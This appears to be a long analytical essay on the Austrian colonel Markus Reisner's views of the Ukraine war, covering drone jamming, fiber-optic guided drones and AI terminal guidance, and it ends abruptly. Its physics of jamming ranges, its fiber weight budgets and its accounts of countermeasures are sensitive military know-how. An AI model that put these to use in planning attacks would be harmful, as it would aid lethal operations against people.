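# Markus Reisner on Electronic Warfare, Fiber-Optic Drones and Autonomous Weapons in Ukraine

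## Markus Reisner and the jamming of radio-controlled drones

Markus Reisner is an Austrian colonel and military historian who became widely known for his analyses of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022. He heads the institute for officer training at the Theresian Military Academy. He often discusses electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors. Most small drones over the Ukrainian front have needed a radio link to a pilot, and each army tries to cut the other's links. Reisner treats this as a race in which one side fields a weapon that works, the other finds a way to stop it, and the first side then looks for one the other cannot stop.

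Reisner was researching drones well before the invasion. His book *Robotic Wars*, on unmanned weapons, came out in 2018. Christian Väth, who wrote the handbook *The Tactical Drone* (2022) with him, names *Robotic Wars* as an influence in SPARTANAT's *Christian Vaeth und seine taktische Drohne*. In 2024 Reisner and Kristóf Nagy, a former German infantryman, published *Defense against Drones*, a short manual. *Colonel Dr. Markus Reisner, PhD*, a short biography from CNSS, a strategic studies network on whose board he sits, lists a doctorate in history, a second from the University of Vienna's law faculty, and service in Afghanistan, Iraq and Mali, among other places.

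Reisner observes the war from outside and relies largely on what the two armies and their supporters post online. The Theresian Military Academy's *Russisch-Ukrainischer Krieg* page collects his video briefings, and the German broadcaster ntv has interviewed him on Mondays. The website Aussiedlerbote reposted several of the ntv interviews in English, but the translations are too rough to rely on much for his exact wording. In one of them, *The Ukrainians were invisible to the Russians*, from November 2023, the interviewer asked about a Ukrainian claim to have pushed the Russians up to eight kilometers back from the Dnipro river. Reisner would not confirm it without videos from several sides showing Ukrainian soldiers in a village or on a railroad line, and he was equally cautious about a figure of 3,500 Russian losses. This method works for establishing who holds a village, but much less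 well for estimating rates, including some of his most striking claims about jamming, because armies publish their hits and seldom the flights that crashed.

### How a jammer breaks the link

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small drone that a pilot flies while watching its camera image through goggles. It often carries an explosive charge and is used only once. It depends on two radio links, one that sends the pilot's commands to the drone and one that sends video back. If the command link fails, the pilot cannot steer, and if the video link fails, the pilot cannot see where the drone is going. Many longer-range weapons have no pilot and navigate by satellite, usually GPS, so they must pick up faint signals from satellites about 20,000 km above the Earth.

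Jamming means drowning out a radio signal with a stronger one, so that the receiver cannot use it. What matters is how strong the two signals are at the receiver. In free space a radio wave spreads over an ever larger sphere, and the power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of the distance. If pilot and jammer have equal transmitters and antennas and use the same frequency, everything cancels except the two distances:

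jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If a jammer beside the target transmits with the same power as a pilot 5.5 km away, the two signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway. With 1.1 km to go, the jammer's signal is 16 times stronger. At 500 m from the target, it is 100 times stronger, because the pilot is ten times as far from the drone as the jammer is. At 100 m, it is about 2,900 times stronger. Jamming therefore works best near the target, and a jammer there can be small. At 500 m, one with a hundredth of the pilot's power matches the pilot's signal. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 18 seconds to cover that last half-kilometer, long enough for a truck to leave the spot where the pilot last aimed.

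The video link is harder to jam from beside the target because its receiver is with the pilot. A jammer there is slightly farther from the receiver than the drone is, so distance gives it no advantage. To block the video, the enemy needs a far stronger transmitter, an antenna that concentrates its power on the pilot, or a jammer closer to the pilot.

The ground often blocks a drone's radio link even without a jammer. At the frequencies that drones use, radio travels more or less in straight lines. Over smooth ground, an antenna's radio horizon in kilometers is roughly 4.1 times the square root of its height in meters. A pilot's antenna 2 m up can reach a drone at 100 m altitude out to about 47 km, but a drone 1 m above the ground only out to about 10 km. Hills, buildings and rows of trees block the path much sooner. When a drone dives toward a vehicle behind a rise, the pilot loses contact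 in both directions, while the jammer on the vehicle has a clear line of sight to the drone. A hill can also help the attacker by shielding the drone from the jammer until the drone clears the crest.

All this assumes that the jammer is on the right frequency. If its operators do not know which of a hundred channels the pilot is using and have to spread its power over all of them, it loses its hundredfold advantage at 500 m. Knowing the enemy's frequencies therefore matters as much as being close, which explains much of what Reisner says about captured weapons.

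Satellite navigation is easier to jam. By the same rule, a signal from a jammer 20 km from a missile arrives a million times stronger than one from an equally powerful transmitter on a satellite 20,000 km away. *Der Vater aller Dinge belehrt uns*, a collection on the Austrian defense ministry's website to which Reisner contributed, credits Russia's mobile R-330Zh Zhitel jammer with degrading satellite-guided shells and rockets at up to 30 km.

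### What Reisner reported in late 2023

In Aussiedlerbote's *Ukrainians are "beset by swarms of drones"*, Reisner says that the Russians could now jam around three quarters of Ukraine's drones. The repost is undated, but its contents suggest the first half of November 2023. He estimates that about one battalion of Ukrainians is across the Dnipro, and the Institute for the Study of War recorded Russian claims of a force that size on 7 November.

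According to Reisner, Ukraine was losing an advantage it had created. Hobbyists had developed FPV drones for racing. Ukrainians in small workshops added explosives, such as anti-tank rocket warheads, and flew the drones into bunkers and vehicles. Russia then copied the idea, produced its own FPV drones industrially and sent large numbers of them to the front. It also jammed Ukraine's drones, which no longer worked as well as they had a few months earlier.

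Reisner saw the same decline in Western missiles. The Storm Shadow cruise missile, its French version SCALP and the American ATACMS ballistic missile had at first brought Ukraine spectacular successes. These became rarer, and he said one had to assume that Russian GPS jamming was the cause. His evidence was indirect. In one recent attack on a ship, Ukraine had launched many cruise missiles and apparently only one had hit. He made a similar argument in the summer of 2024 in Aussiedlerbote's *Ukrainians and Russians face each other near Vovchansk like in Stalingrad*, saying that if Western precision weapons still worked, pictures of wrecked Russian bases would appear every week, but they appeared about once a month.

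Fewer pictures could equally be the result of fewer missiles, better air defense or the Russians moving their bases. The missiles also don't rely on GPS alone. Storm Shadow, for example, compares the terrain below with a stored map and uses an infrared camera near the target, so jamming makes it less accurate but doesn't leave it without guidance. Excalibur, an artillery shell that relies heavily on GPS, is a stronger case. Reisner said in the same interview that only six in a hundred reached their target. He gave no source for the number, but a shell that depends on GPS would be expected to miss more often when the signal is jammed.

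Ukraine also used jamming successfully. In the south, north of Kherson, Ukrainian forces massed their jammers along the Dnipro and created what Reisner called local bubbles, where Russia could hardly use its reconnaissance drones. Without those drones, the Russians could not find targets for their artillery or bombs. Protected by the jamming and morning fog, Ukrainian soldiers crossed the river by boat, built at least three bridgeheads and eventually brought over a few armored vehicles. Ukraine had too few jammers to do the same in the northeast at the same time.

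ISW's reporting supports the claim that the crossing took place, but not the explanation for it. Reisner partly credited the fog, and nobody can now separate its effect from that of the jammers. The jamming bubbles also did not stop every attack. Russian aircraft dropped glide bombs on the bridgehead from a safe distance. By about 27 November, in Aussiedlerbote's *It's a ruthless situation for the Ukrainians on the Dnipro*, Reisner was describing Russian drones with thermal cameras that hunted the supply boats day and night at Krynky, the largest bridgehead.

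### How solid is "three quarters"?

"Modern Warfare 2.0?", Reisner's chapter in *Der Vater aller Dinge belehrt uns*, repeats the figure rather than giving a new estimate. He finished the chapter no earlier than July 2024, but the passage follows the interview almost word for word, including the hobbyists and their goggles, and still compares the situation with "the months before." Its footnote cites a Reuters report of 9 November 2023 about Ukrainian drone pilots who feared that their early advantage over Russia was gone. The figure is therefore an estimate for November 2023, not for 2024.

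It is also unclear what the number measures. It could mean that three in four flights failed, that Russia could jam three in four of the models in use, or that its jammers covered three quarters of the front. These would be very different situations for a Ukrainian company commander. In the chapter, Reisner says only that the Russians deflect the drones and stop them from being used for precise attacks.

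Other reports from the same weeks also describe a change. In *The Invisible War in Ukraine Being Fought Over Radio Waves*, Mozur and Krolik (2023) described drones from the German firm Quantum Systems that had worked smoothly for months and then began to crash at the front with little explanation. But ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 25, 2023* (2023) judged Russian electronic warfare to be inconsistent across the front, so Ukraine could still use drones to find and strike targets. It also cited Russian sources who complained about their own equipment and credited better Ukrainian electronic warfare and aerial reconnaissance for Ukrainian advances south of Bakhmut that September. These complaints deserve some weight because they run against the sources' own interest.

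ISW assessed where jamming worked but did not measure the share of drones it stopped, so its finding cannot confirm or refute a percentage. It does suggest that the three-quarters rate did not hold everywhere. Reisner's account of Kherson also suggests this, because if an army can mass jammers in one sector only by going without them in another, the rate must vary widely between sectors. The safest reading is that by November 2023 Russia could stop most Ukrainian drones where it had many jammers, and that three quarters was an informed guess at the overall effect.

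### Measure and countermeasure

In his chapter, Reisner writes that how much drones matter depends on industrial strength and the race between drones and countermeasures. In the interviews, he described how this race works. A new weapon succeeds at first, but eventually some examples crash, and the enemy collects and studies them to learn which frequency they use. The enemy then jams that frequency, and the success rate drops. Before the manufacturer can design a fix, it has to work out which frequency bands and jammers the enemy is using. According to Reisner, that takes years or even decades in peacetime, and still takes months in war. In the summer of 2024, some suppliers were already showing jam-resistant products at arms fairs, but Ukraine had one or two such systems for a front of 1,200 km.

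Reisner said the United States hesitates to hand over certain weapons, and altered the Abrams tanks it did send, because it does not want Russia to study the originals. The United States also studies Russian equipment, and one of the first Pantsir air defense systems to leave Ukraine went there for examination by way of the Ramstein air base. Reisner did not expect better hardware to give lasting protection against jamming. The maker of the German Taurus cruise missile calls it especially resistant to interference, but Reisner said that only use would show whether this was true, and that the Russians would then need some time to adapt.

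Reisner argued that Western weapons started far behind because the West had spent twenty years building them for Iraq and Afghanistan, against opponents who could not jam anything. Russia had kept and developed the skills it had in the Cold War.

*War in the Spectrum*, a 2025 analysis by the Consortium for Defence Information, describes Russian electronic warfare in 2022 as a failure. Russia relied on a few large systems meant to cover wide areas. They could not keep up with the advance, they disrupted Russia's own units, and their powerful emissions revealed their position to Ukrainian artillery, which destroyed dozens of them. Russia recovered in 2023, when it moved the heavy equipment back several kilometers and put small, expendable jammers near the front. Ukraine spread its own jammers down to company level, a change most visible in 2024 and 2025. It also began to feed false satellite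 positions to Russian drones, missiles and glide bombs, a technique called spoofing. In early results, weapons landed 5 to 10 km off target.

In November 2023, Reisner described one moment in a contest between drones and jamming in which the advantage had already shifted once. Jamming also carries a risk, because a jammer is a radio transmitter that anyone with the right receiver can find and shell.

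An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) goes further, arguing that Ukraine, with Western and commercial help, outpaced Russia's electronic and information warfare altogether. But its main examples are satellite communications such as Starlink, so the two views are about different parts of the war. Ukraine could keep its internet access and still lose thousands of FPV drones.

Nagy said in SPARTANAT's *We urgently need drone defense* (2024) that what works today may be obsolete tomorrow, and that an army relying on one powerful jammer will fail against the variety of drones in use. An army also needs guns, cyber measures and attacks on the enemy's drone supplies.

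Industrial strength, the second of Reisner's factors, can make up for a lot of jamming. Capaul (2025), in *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, puts Ukraine's output of small drones in 2024 at about 1.3 million, and the price of the most common type at around $500. If jamming stops three of every four, each drone that gets through costs $2,000, which is still very little to spend on destroying a truck or an artillery piece. In his chapter, Reisner thought this factor favored Russia, which built more and better drones. He listed Ukraine's small workshops as a weakness and noted that its industry suffered from air attacks and Chinese export restrictions. He later changed his mind. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine's 'drone army' a nightmare for Russian invaders*, he calls the drone army the key to Ukraine's success and credits well-funded, decentralized, large-scale production.

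### The glass battlefield

Reisner calls the overall result the glass battlefield (*gläsernes Gefechtsfeld*), a front where drones let each side see what the other does. He was already using the term in November 2023, when he gave the example of smoke from bunker stoves. Soldiers need the stoves to keep warm in winter, and drone pilots look for the flues. Some videos showed drones dropping hand grenades down them.

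In *Drones are revolutionizing warfare*, a 2024 interview with Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, Reisner said that with tens of thousands of drones in the air, it was no longer possible to maneuver or prepare an attack. He compared the situation to the First World War, when barbed wire and machine guns produced a stalemate that ended with the arrival of tanks. He said the equivalent of the tank today would be mastery of the electromagnetic field, and more precisely a breakthrough in radio communication with drones. He took the point from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief until February 2024, who had written that his army needed an invention on the scale of gunpowder.

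Distance partly explains how the battlefield could be transparent for both sides if Russia could jam most Ukrainian drones. An FPV drone has to fly right up to its target, where the jamming is strongest and the pilot's signal is weakest. A reconnaissance drone can watch from high up and several kilometers away, with a clear path back to its operator, so jammers that stop an attack may not affect it. Reisner did not spell this out, but the inference from the physics fits his description of a front where everyone sees and fewer can strike.

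The best evidence for his claim is the Dnipro crossing. For a few weeks Ukraine controlled the spectrum over one stretch of river, and its troops could gather and move there unseen. But the bridgeheads never led to a larger advance, because the troops lacked pontoon bridges and heavy equipment and faced glide bombs. Reisner's chapter also lists mines and ambushes with anti-tank missiles among the things that stop an attack, and an army that controlled the spectrum would still have to get past them. The comparison with tanks has a similar weakness, since most historians give new artillery and infantry tactics, and Germany's exhaustion, at least as much credit for ending the deadlock of 1918.

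"No maneuver" is also too strong if taken literally. In the summer of 2024, Reisner himself described Russian assault groups, some on motorcycles and buggies, that gained between 100 m and a kilometer at a time. Drones had stopped armored forces from massing for a breakthrough, and his description has held up on that point. He still saw a stalemate in a briefing reported in April 2026 (Havelock, 2026, *Austrian Colonel Analyzes Russia-Ukraine Drone-Driven Stalemate as Summer Offensive Looms*). DW's *Ukraine's kill zone, where drones hunt humans*, from May 2026, describes a zone up to 30 km deep in which large offensives are nearly impossible.

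By then neither army had found the breakthrough in radio that Reisner had asked for in 2024. Both had put much of their effort into drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, either by steering with a camera or by trailing a fiber-optic cable.

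## Drones guided by fiber-optic cable

A fiber-optic drone exchanges video and commands with its pilot over a thin glass cable that unwinds in flight. A 2025 slide deck from the Österreichisches Bundesheer, the Austrian army, bears the name of Reisner's institute and covers the fighting from June to October of that year. One slide is headed "Fiber optic guided FPV drones" and names the "Molniya FOG UAV," apparently a cable-guided version of a cheap Russian winged drone. This evidence is only a heading and a label, and it is unclear whether Reisner presented the slides himself. No dated statement about the cable in his own words has turned up, though he comments on the war so often that he may well have made one.

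In Havelock's summary of the April 2026 briefing, Reisner describes Russian drone formations such as Rubicon, whose task is to isolate the battlefield, and a zone where even motorcycles have become largely unusable. Rubicon has long experience with fiber-optic drones, but the summary does not mention cables. The following account of the technology therefore comes from soldiers, manufacturers, journalists and analysts, and its connection to Reisner's argument about jamming is an inference.

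### How the cable replaces the radio link

The cable is the kind of optical fiber that carries internet traffic. A transmitter at each end turns electrical signals into light, and a receiver at the other end turns the light back into electrical signals. Commands and video can share one strand by using different wavelengths. The spool usually hangs between the drone's frame and its explosive charge and releases fiber as the drone moves forward. The fiber settles on the ground behind the drone, so the drone doesn't have to drag the whole length through the air. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield*, from spring 2025, compares the system to the American TOW, a Cold War anti-tank missile that trails a wire.

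As a fiber-optic drone's cable gets longer, weight becomes a problem long before signal strength does, because glass fiber loses very little light. Standard telecom fiber loses about 4.5% per kilometer, so roughly 40% of the light is left after 20 km and 10% after 50 km. By comparison, a radio signal in open air is 400 times weaker at 20 km than at 1 km.

A jammer cannot drown out the pilot's signal because its radio waves do not interfere with the light in the cable. It therefore loses its huge advantage close to the target. Fiber-optic control also avoids losses to friendly jamming. The Kyiv Independent reports that drone teams often lose aircraft to their own side's jammers because nobody has coordinated their use.

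The cable link also gives off no radio signal. Soldiers at the front use receivers that pick up radio transmissions from approaching FPV drones, and these receivers cannot detect a drone on a cable. The drone still makes noise, reflects radar and can be visible against the sky, so Volodymyr Makhitko, chief engineer at the Ukrainian manufacturer Technohawk, overstated the cable's advantage when he told The Moscow Times (2025) that it made a drone undetectable.

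Hills also matter much less, because the light carrying the signal follows the cable. A soldier in Fakti's *What pilots say about Ukraine's new weapon* (2025) said that a fiber-optic drone keeps sending pictures behind a hill or after landing there. It can therefore sit beside a road with its camera on until a truck comes past. A drone team commander in Ukraine's Achilles regiment, who goes by "Skhid," told The Kyiv Independent that his pilots valued the cable for flying into hangars and under trees. They can look inside and strike at once if they find something.

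### From Kursk to the rest of the front

*The Fiber-Optic Turn*, a history on a personal website, dates Russia's first use of these drones to spring 2024. The evidence of their use is firmer from August, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. In Ukrinform's *Austrian colonel on Kursk operation*, Reisner called the offensive an attempt to escape the war of attrition Russia had imposed in the Donbas.

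According to Kyiv Post, Ukrainian jammers had made Russia's ordinary reconnaissance and attack drones useless during the advance. Videos posted on 12 and 18 August then appeared to show fiber-optic drones hitting Ukrainian BTR-4 armored vehicles near the village of Giri. Kyiv Post could not confirm the footage's origin, but the picture was unusually clear. The sequence fits the race Reisner described a year earlier. Ukraine used jammers to cover an advance, as it had on the Dnipro, but this time Russia had a drone jammers could not affect.

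In Reisner's account of 2023, Ukrainians improvised FPV drones and Russia copied them, but the first fiber-optic model to reach the front in large numbers was Russian, the Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky. It came from Ushkuinik, a project founded by Aleksey Chadaev, a political scientist turned volunteer. Samuel Bendett, an analyst who follows such groups, told The Kyiv Independent that Russian bloggers and military figures had been demanding since 2023 that Russia achieve its own breakthrough rather than just match Ukraine.

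The new fiber-optic drones suited conditions in Kursk. Sutea (2026) explains in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that the Ukrainians there depended on a single supply route from Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. Every truck had to use the same road, so pilots did not need to search a wide area for targets. A Ukrainian medic in Sudzha said that the drones watched all the routes and that no ammunition or food could get through. Ukraine withdrew from Kursk in March 2025, after seven months.

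According to Sutea's figures, Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did, whereas Reisner's 2026 briefing put Russia's equipment losses in the war overall at about twice Ukraine's. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to fiber-optic drones. A mortar battery commander told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that his unit faced constant glide bombs and a mass of FPV drones of all kinds. In Espreso's *Russia's fiber-optic drone capabilities strengthened in Kursk* (2025), a Ukrainian major still called the front stable on 20 February, half a year after the first fiber-optic strikes. The position collapsed only when Russian ground assaults intensified.

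Sutea also found that a disproportionate share of Russia's fiber-optic strikes up to September 2025 took place in Kursk. He counted videos from Russian war bloggers, a method with the same weakness as Reisner's, which judges weapons by published hits. If anything, the bias is worse here, because fiber-optic drones record their hits in perfect quality.

Rubicon and other experienced units then moved to Donetsk. A soldier near Toretsk told The Kyiv Independent that his brigade had lost all its medical evacuation vehicles within a month. In April 2025 the drones reached Kostiantynivka, a supply hub just over 10 km from the front. By August, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) that Russia's combined drone tactics were probably having some of the effects of an air campaign against the area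 just behind the front. This is close to what Reisner meant by isolating the battlefield, although fiber-optic drones were only one of the means.

Ukraine was late to adopt fiber-optic drones. Skhid's team received its first ones in late winter 2025 and used them only when it had to. That March, Kyrylo Veres, commander of the K-2 drone regiment, estimated that about one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using fiber-optic drones effectively. Manufacturers responded quickly, and by Sutea's count Ukraine approved more than 80 domestic designs within months.

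Ukraine had still not closed the gap by January 2026, when its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that the two armies used roughly the same number of drones overall but that Ukraine was only "catching up" in fiber-optic ones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported a sharp rise in output alongside continuing complaints from the troops. Sutea, writing a month later, thought Ukraine was ahead in some respects and gave range as his main example. These accounts can both be right, since Ukraine could lead in range and still have too few fiber-optic drones.

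Ranges have grown fast. In spring 2025, most of Skhid's spools held 10 km of fiber, a few held 15 km, and 20 km spools were still being tested. By February 2026, the Ukrainian drone unit Birds of Magyar had a model that reached about 40 km, according to Sutea. An analyst in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported cables of 50 km in some cases. Serhii Lavrentiev, a Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region, said in Gwara Media (2026) that Russian spools held 50 km, up from 20 or 30 km the year before. These figures are cable lengths, so a drone that has to fly around obstacles will cover less distance in a straight line.

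Lavrentiev said that 90% of the drones Russia used for attacks in his area were fiber-optic. This is one soldier's figure for one part of the front, and it may be too high because soldiers mostly notice the drones that reach them. For example, if jammers stopped three of every four radio drones before anyone saw them, and all the fiber-optic ones arrived, a 90% share of arrivals would mean that about 70% of the drones launched were fiber-optic. That would still be a large change from 2024.

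### The price of the cable

A drone has to lift its entire cable at takeoff. Standard fiber is a quarter of a millimeter thick with its coating and weighs roughly 70 g per kilometer. A drone that can lift 3.5 kg has 2.8 kg left for the explosive charge if it carries 10 km of fiber. With 20 km it has 2.1 kg left, about enough for a typical anti-tank rocket warhead. With 40 km it has only 0.7 kg left, and with 50 km nothing, before counting the spool's casing. Thinner fiber helps somewhat, but beyond about 20 km this drone would need a bigger airframe.

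Bigger airframes also have drawbacks. The Kyiv Independent describes fiber-optic drones as slower, less agile and easier to shoot down than ordinary FPVs. RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War* gives a top speed of 60 km/h for models that Ukraine was testing. In Kyiv Post's *Drone War, Up Close*, soldiers near Pokrovsk said in May 2025 that the longer coils needed for longer flights also drained the battery sooner.

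The fiber can also catch or break. The Atlantic Council names trees and pylons as common obstacles. If the fiber breaks, the pilot immediately loses video and control. Pilots therefore have to think about where the cable will fall behind the drone as well as where the drone is going, and tight turns or circling over a target become risky. The fiber is highly reflective in sunlight, and Skhid said it could lead the enemy back to the launch site, so his team had to change positions more often.

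Most good-quality fiber comes from China. In 2025 Ukrainian units could buy finished spools on the online marketplace AliExpress. An engineer in Ukraine's Azov Brigade said that domestic manufacturers were beginning to replace these imports, and in February 2025 Ukraine's drone forces presented a domestic spool called Silkworm. Making spools in Ukraine does not end the dependence on Chinese fiber, however. Both armies also fly radio drones, so Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine’s drone weakness* (2025) is wrong to credit Beijing with making electronic warfare obsolete "overnight." In September 2025, sources on both sides told the Institute for the Study of War that Russia was using winged Molniya-2 drones to carry smaller drones or relay signals to them, which extended the smaller drones' reach past 25 km.

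Whether a cable is worth its cost depends on how much jamming there is. If jamming stops three in four $500 radio drones, each arrival costs $2,000, so a fiber-optic drone that gets through half the time is the better buy at any price below $1,000. If jamming stops only one in four, each arrival by radio costs about $670, and the fiber-optic drone would have to cost less than $335, which is below the price of the radio drone. The soldiers near Pokrovsk called the coils cheap, but even a cheap coil adds to a drone's price. This helps explain why cables would be most attractive where there are the most jammers, and why Skhid's team kept flying mostly by radio.

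### Stopping a drone that jammers cannot affect

Without jamming, the defender has to stop the drone physically. Both armies have built long tunnels of light netting over supply roads. Nets work the same way against any small drone, however its pilot controls it, but they have to be closed. The Kyiv Independent mentions videos of Russian fiber-optic drones flying in underneath and hitting vehicles inside. Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas* shows engineers still stringing nets over roads in the Donetsk region in November 2025. Their willingness to keep doing such dangerous work suggests that nets are of some use, but it gives little indication of how many drones they stop.

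Soldiers also shoot at the drones, though Sutea calls the shotgun a last resort. The drones' lower speed helps a little, since one flying at 60 km/h takes 3 seconds to cover the final 50 m, compared with 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h. The harder part is noticing the drone in time, because radio receivers can't detect it. Sutea lists radar, acoustic sensors and experimental AI detection as possible replacements. Interceptor drones can ram a fiber-optic drone as well as any other, but their crews also need to know it is coming.

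A soldier can cut the fiber, but to save the target he has to find the right strand while the drone is still in the air. A 10 km flight at 60 km/h lasts only ten minutes, and old fiber already covers the fields. Attacking the pilot would stop many flights at once, but the pilot sends no radio commands that would reveal his position, and a longer cable lets him sit farther back. To find him, the defender has to rely on glinting fiber and reconnaissance drones.

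Sutea concludes that there is no single answer, and he gives no success rates for any of these defenses. Russia kept expanding its use of fiber-optic drones in the Kharkiv region in 2026, which is the best evidence, though indirect, that the defenses fall short. dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (September 2026) named limited range and payload as the drone's weaknesses, and both come from the weight of the spool.

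### A pilot all the way to impact

In 2024 Reisner hoped for a breakthrough in radio communication with drones that would let armies maneuver again. Fiber-optic cable solved the jamming problem by replacing the radio link, but it did not bring maneuver back. It helped Russia in Kursk, where the defenders had one road. Elsewhere, once both sides had cable-guided drones, they mainly made the area behind the front more dangerous.

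The cable also defeated jamming while keeping a human in control of the attack. The pilot sees the target until the last moment, can tell an ambulance from an ammunition truck if the picture allows it, and can turn the drone away. When Russian engineers took up the idea, both armies were already working on software that would steer a drone by camera after it lost its link. According to The Kyiv Independent, the Russians chose the cable partly because that software was often less reliable than a good pilot and needed more expensive hardware on board.

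That choice keeps the demand for pilots high, because each fiber-optic drone needs a trained pilot from launch to impact, which takes 20 minutes for a 20 km flight at 60 km/h.

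## Drones that steer themselves to the target by camera

On 8 June 2026, Reisner told ntv that AI was bringing "an evolutionary step" in war. *Mit KI erleben wir einen Evolutionsschritt im Krieg* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports that he credited AI with helping Ukraine to hold the Russians at the front and to hit oil export facilities far behind it, and that he saw a new phase of the war beginning. His claim is about AI in general and could also apply to software that plans strikes or analyzes intelligence. The sources consulted include no dated statement by Reisner about drones that finish an attack without a radio link. The evidence on how these drones work, and how often they hit, comes from soldiers, officials, manufacturers and analysts.

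His timing fits the spread of such drones. A year earlier, Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described a race between Russia and Ukraine to build drones that could get around jamming and depend less on human operators. The newsletter Trench Art dates the first large-scale use of AI terminal guidance on FPV drones to 2025. Winged "middle strike" drones followed in 2026.

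### From the pilot's mark to impact

Terminal guidance is steering during the last part of the flight. On an ordinary FPV drone, the pilot does this by radio. On a camera-guided drone, the pilot still flies to the area and searches for a target, but then marks it in the video and hands over control. Machine vision software locates the marked object in each new frame. If the object has drifted to the left of the image, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting this way until it hits.

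Kateryna Bondar's report for the think tank CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes the situation at the end of 2024. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system for the report. The pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and from then on one program tracked the truck while another flew the drone.

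After the handover, the drone needs no outside signal, so it can keep flying close to the target, where jamming is strongest. The portable jammers that Russian troops place beside valuable equipment have a radius of about 200 to 300 m, according to CSIS. If the pilot marks the target when the drone is 1 km away from it, the drone is still outside that zone. At 100 km/h, the drone crosses the last 300 m in 11 seconds, and it stays on course even if the jammer cuts off the pilot the whole time.

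Onboard guidance also helps where there is no jammer. The drone can keep steering toward its target when a hill blocks its signal to the pilot during the dive. Onboard guidance also removes the delay in the radio link, which Bondar puts at two to three seconds. In that time, a truck driving at 64 km/h moves 35 to 53 m. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex describes a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says he could not have hit it without the guidance.

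The pilot still has to fly the drone close enough to see the target, and jamming farther out can break the link on the way. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot can switch the drone to a mode that holds its height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jammed area. The link has to come back on the other side for the pilot to mark a target, so this doesn't work if jamming covers the whole approach.

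Unlike the pilot of a fiber-optic drone, the pilot of a self-steering drone cannot stop the attack once the link is lost, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

*Ukranian Drones*, a repost of what appears to be a New York Times report, describes one such attack from 2025. A soldier named Lipa switched a Bumblebee drone to automatic control above a building that human-piloted drones had missed. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down, kept correcting its course and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had hurt any Russian soldiers.

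### Four abilities behind the phrase "AI drone"

People use "AI drone" for at least four abilities, and a drone can have one without the others.

The most common form of self-steering is following a target that a human has chosen, and both armies now use it regularly. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the drones it contracted that year. The Fourth Law was already mass-producing its modules, which dozens of drone manufacturers were installing. By January 2026, drones on both sides were sometimes completing the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. In November, Fuchs wrote in *KI am Schlachtfeld* (2026) that both sides' drones were increasingly flying with the help of AI.

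Recognizing types of target is harder, because the software has to label something as a tank, a truck or a person before anyone has marked it. It compares the image with patterns it learned from many example pictures. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a kit the size of a bar of soap that it says can detect vehicles and soldiers from 1 km away. CSIS reports that the usual recognition distance in combat had grown from 300 m to about 1 km, but that front-line use at the end of 2024 did not go beyond basic recognition and tracking.

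In June 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry described long-range drones that identify military equipment in live video during the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Some drones therefore use this kind of recognition, probably in most cases to help a pilot or find a target that planners picked in advance. More ambitious versions are still in development. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* says Ukraine is using its battlefield data to train software to recognize troop movements and behavior patterns as well as vehicles.

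Recognition works best in interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air. According to the newsletter Tech Wars, this is because Russia builds only a few types of drone and the sky is a much simpler background than the ground. In 2026, Ukraine tested an interceptor in combat against a Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that the interceptor had automated 95% of the engagement, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. That percentage depends on how one divides an attack into steps, and the operator's single click may still be the decision to attack.

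A drone can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads, rivers and terrain in its camera images with stored satellite images, much as the Storm Shadow missile compares terrain with a map. Ukraine's long-range drones regularly do this. They have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the Russian border, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defenses. Small, cheap drones were further behind at the end of 2024, when The Fourth Law still listed navigation without GPS as a future step.

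The Lyutyi drone is reportedly behind up to 80% of successful strikes on Russian refineries. At the time of Bondar's report, its operators still flew the final approach to the target mostly by hand. In the ministry's description from June 2026, the onboard computer takes over at that stage. If drones in regular service can do this, it would be one concrete change supporting Reisner's talk of a new phase.

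The fourth ability is choosing targets without a human, and here the evidence is much weaker. The US military calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In June 2026, a Ukrainian manufacturer claimed that drones had attacked soldiers on their own in a trial near Bakhmut, as ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reported. That August, ntv's *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet* ("The drone itself decides whom it kills", 2026) made a similar claim in its headline.

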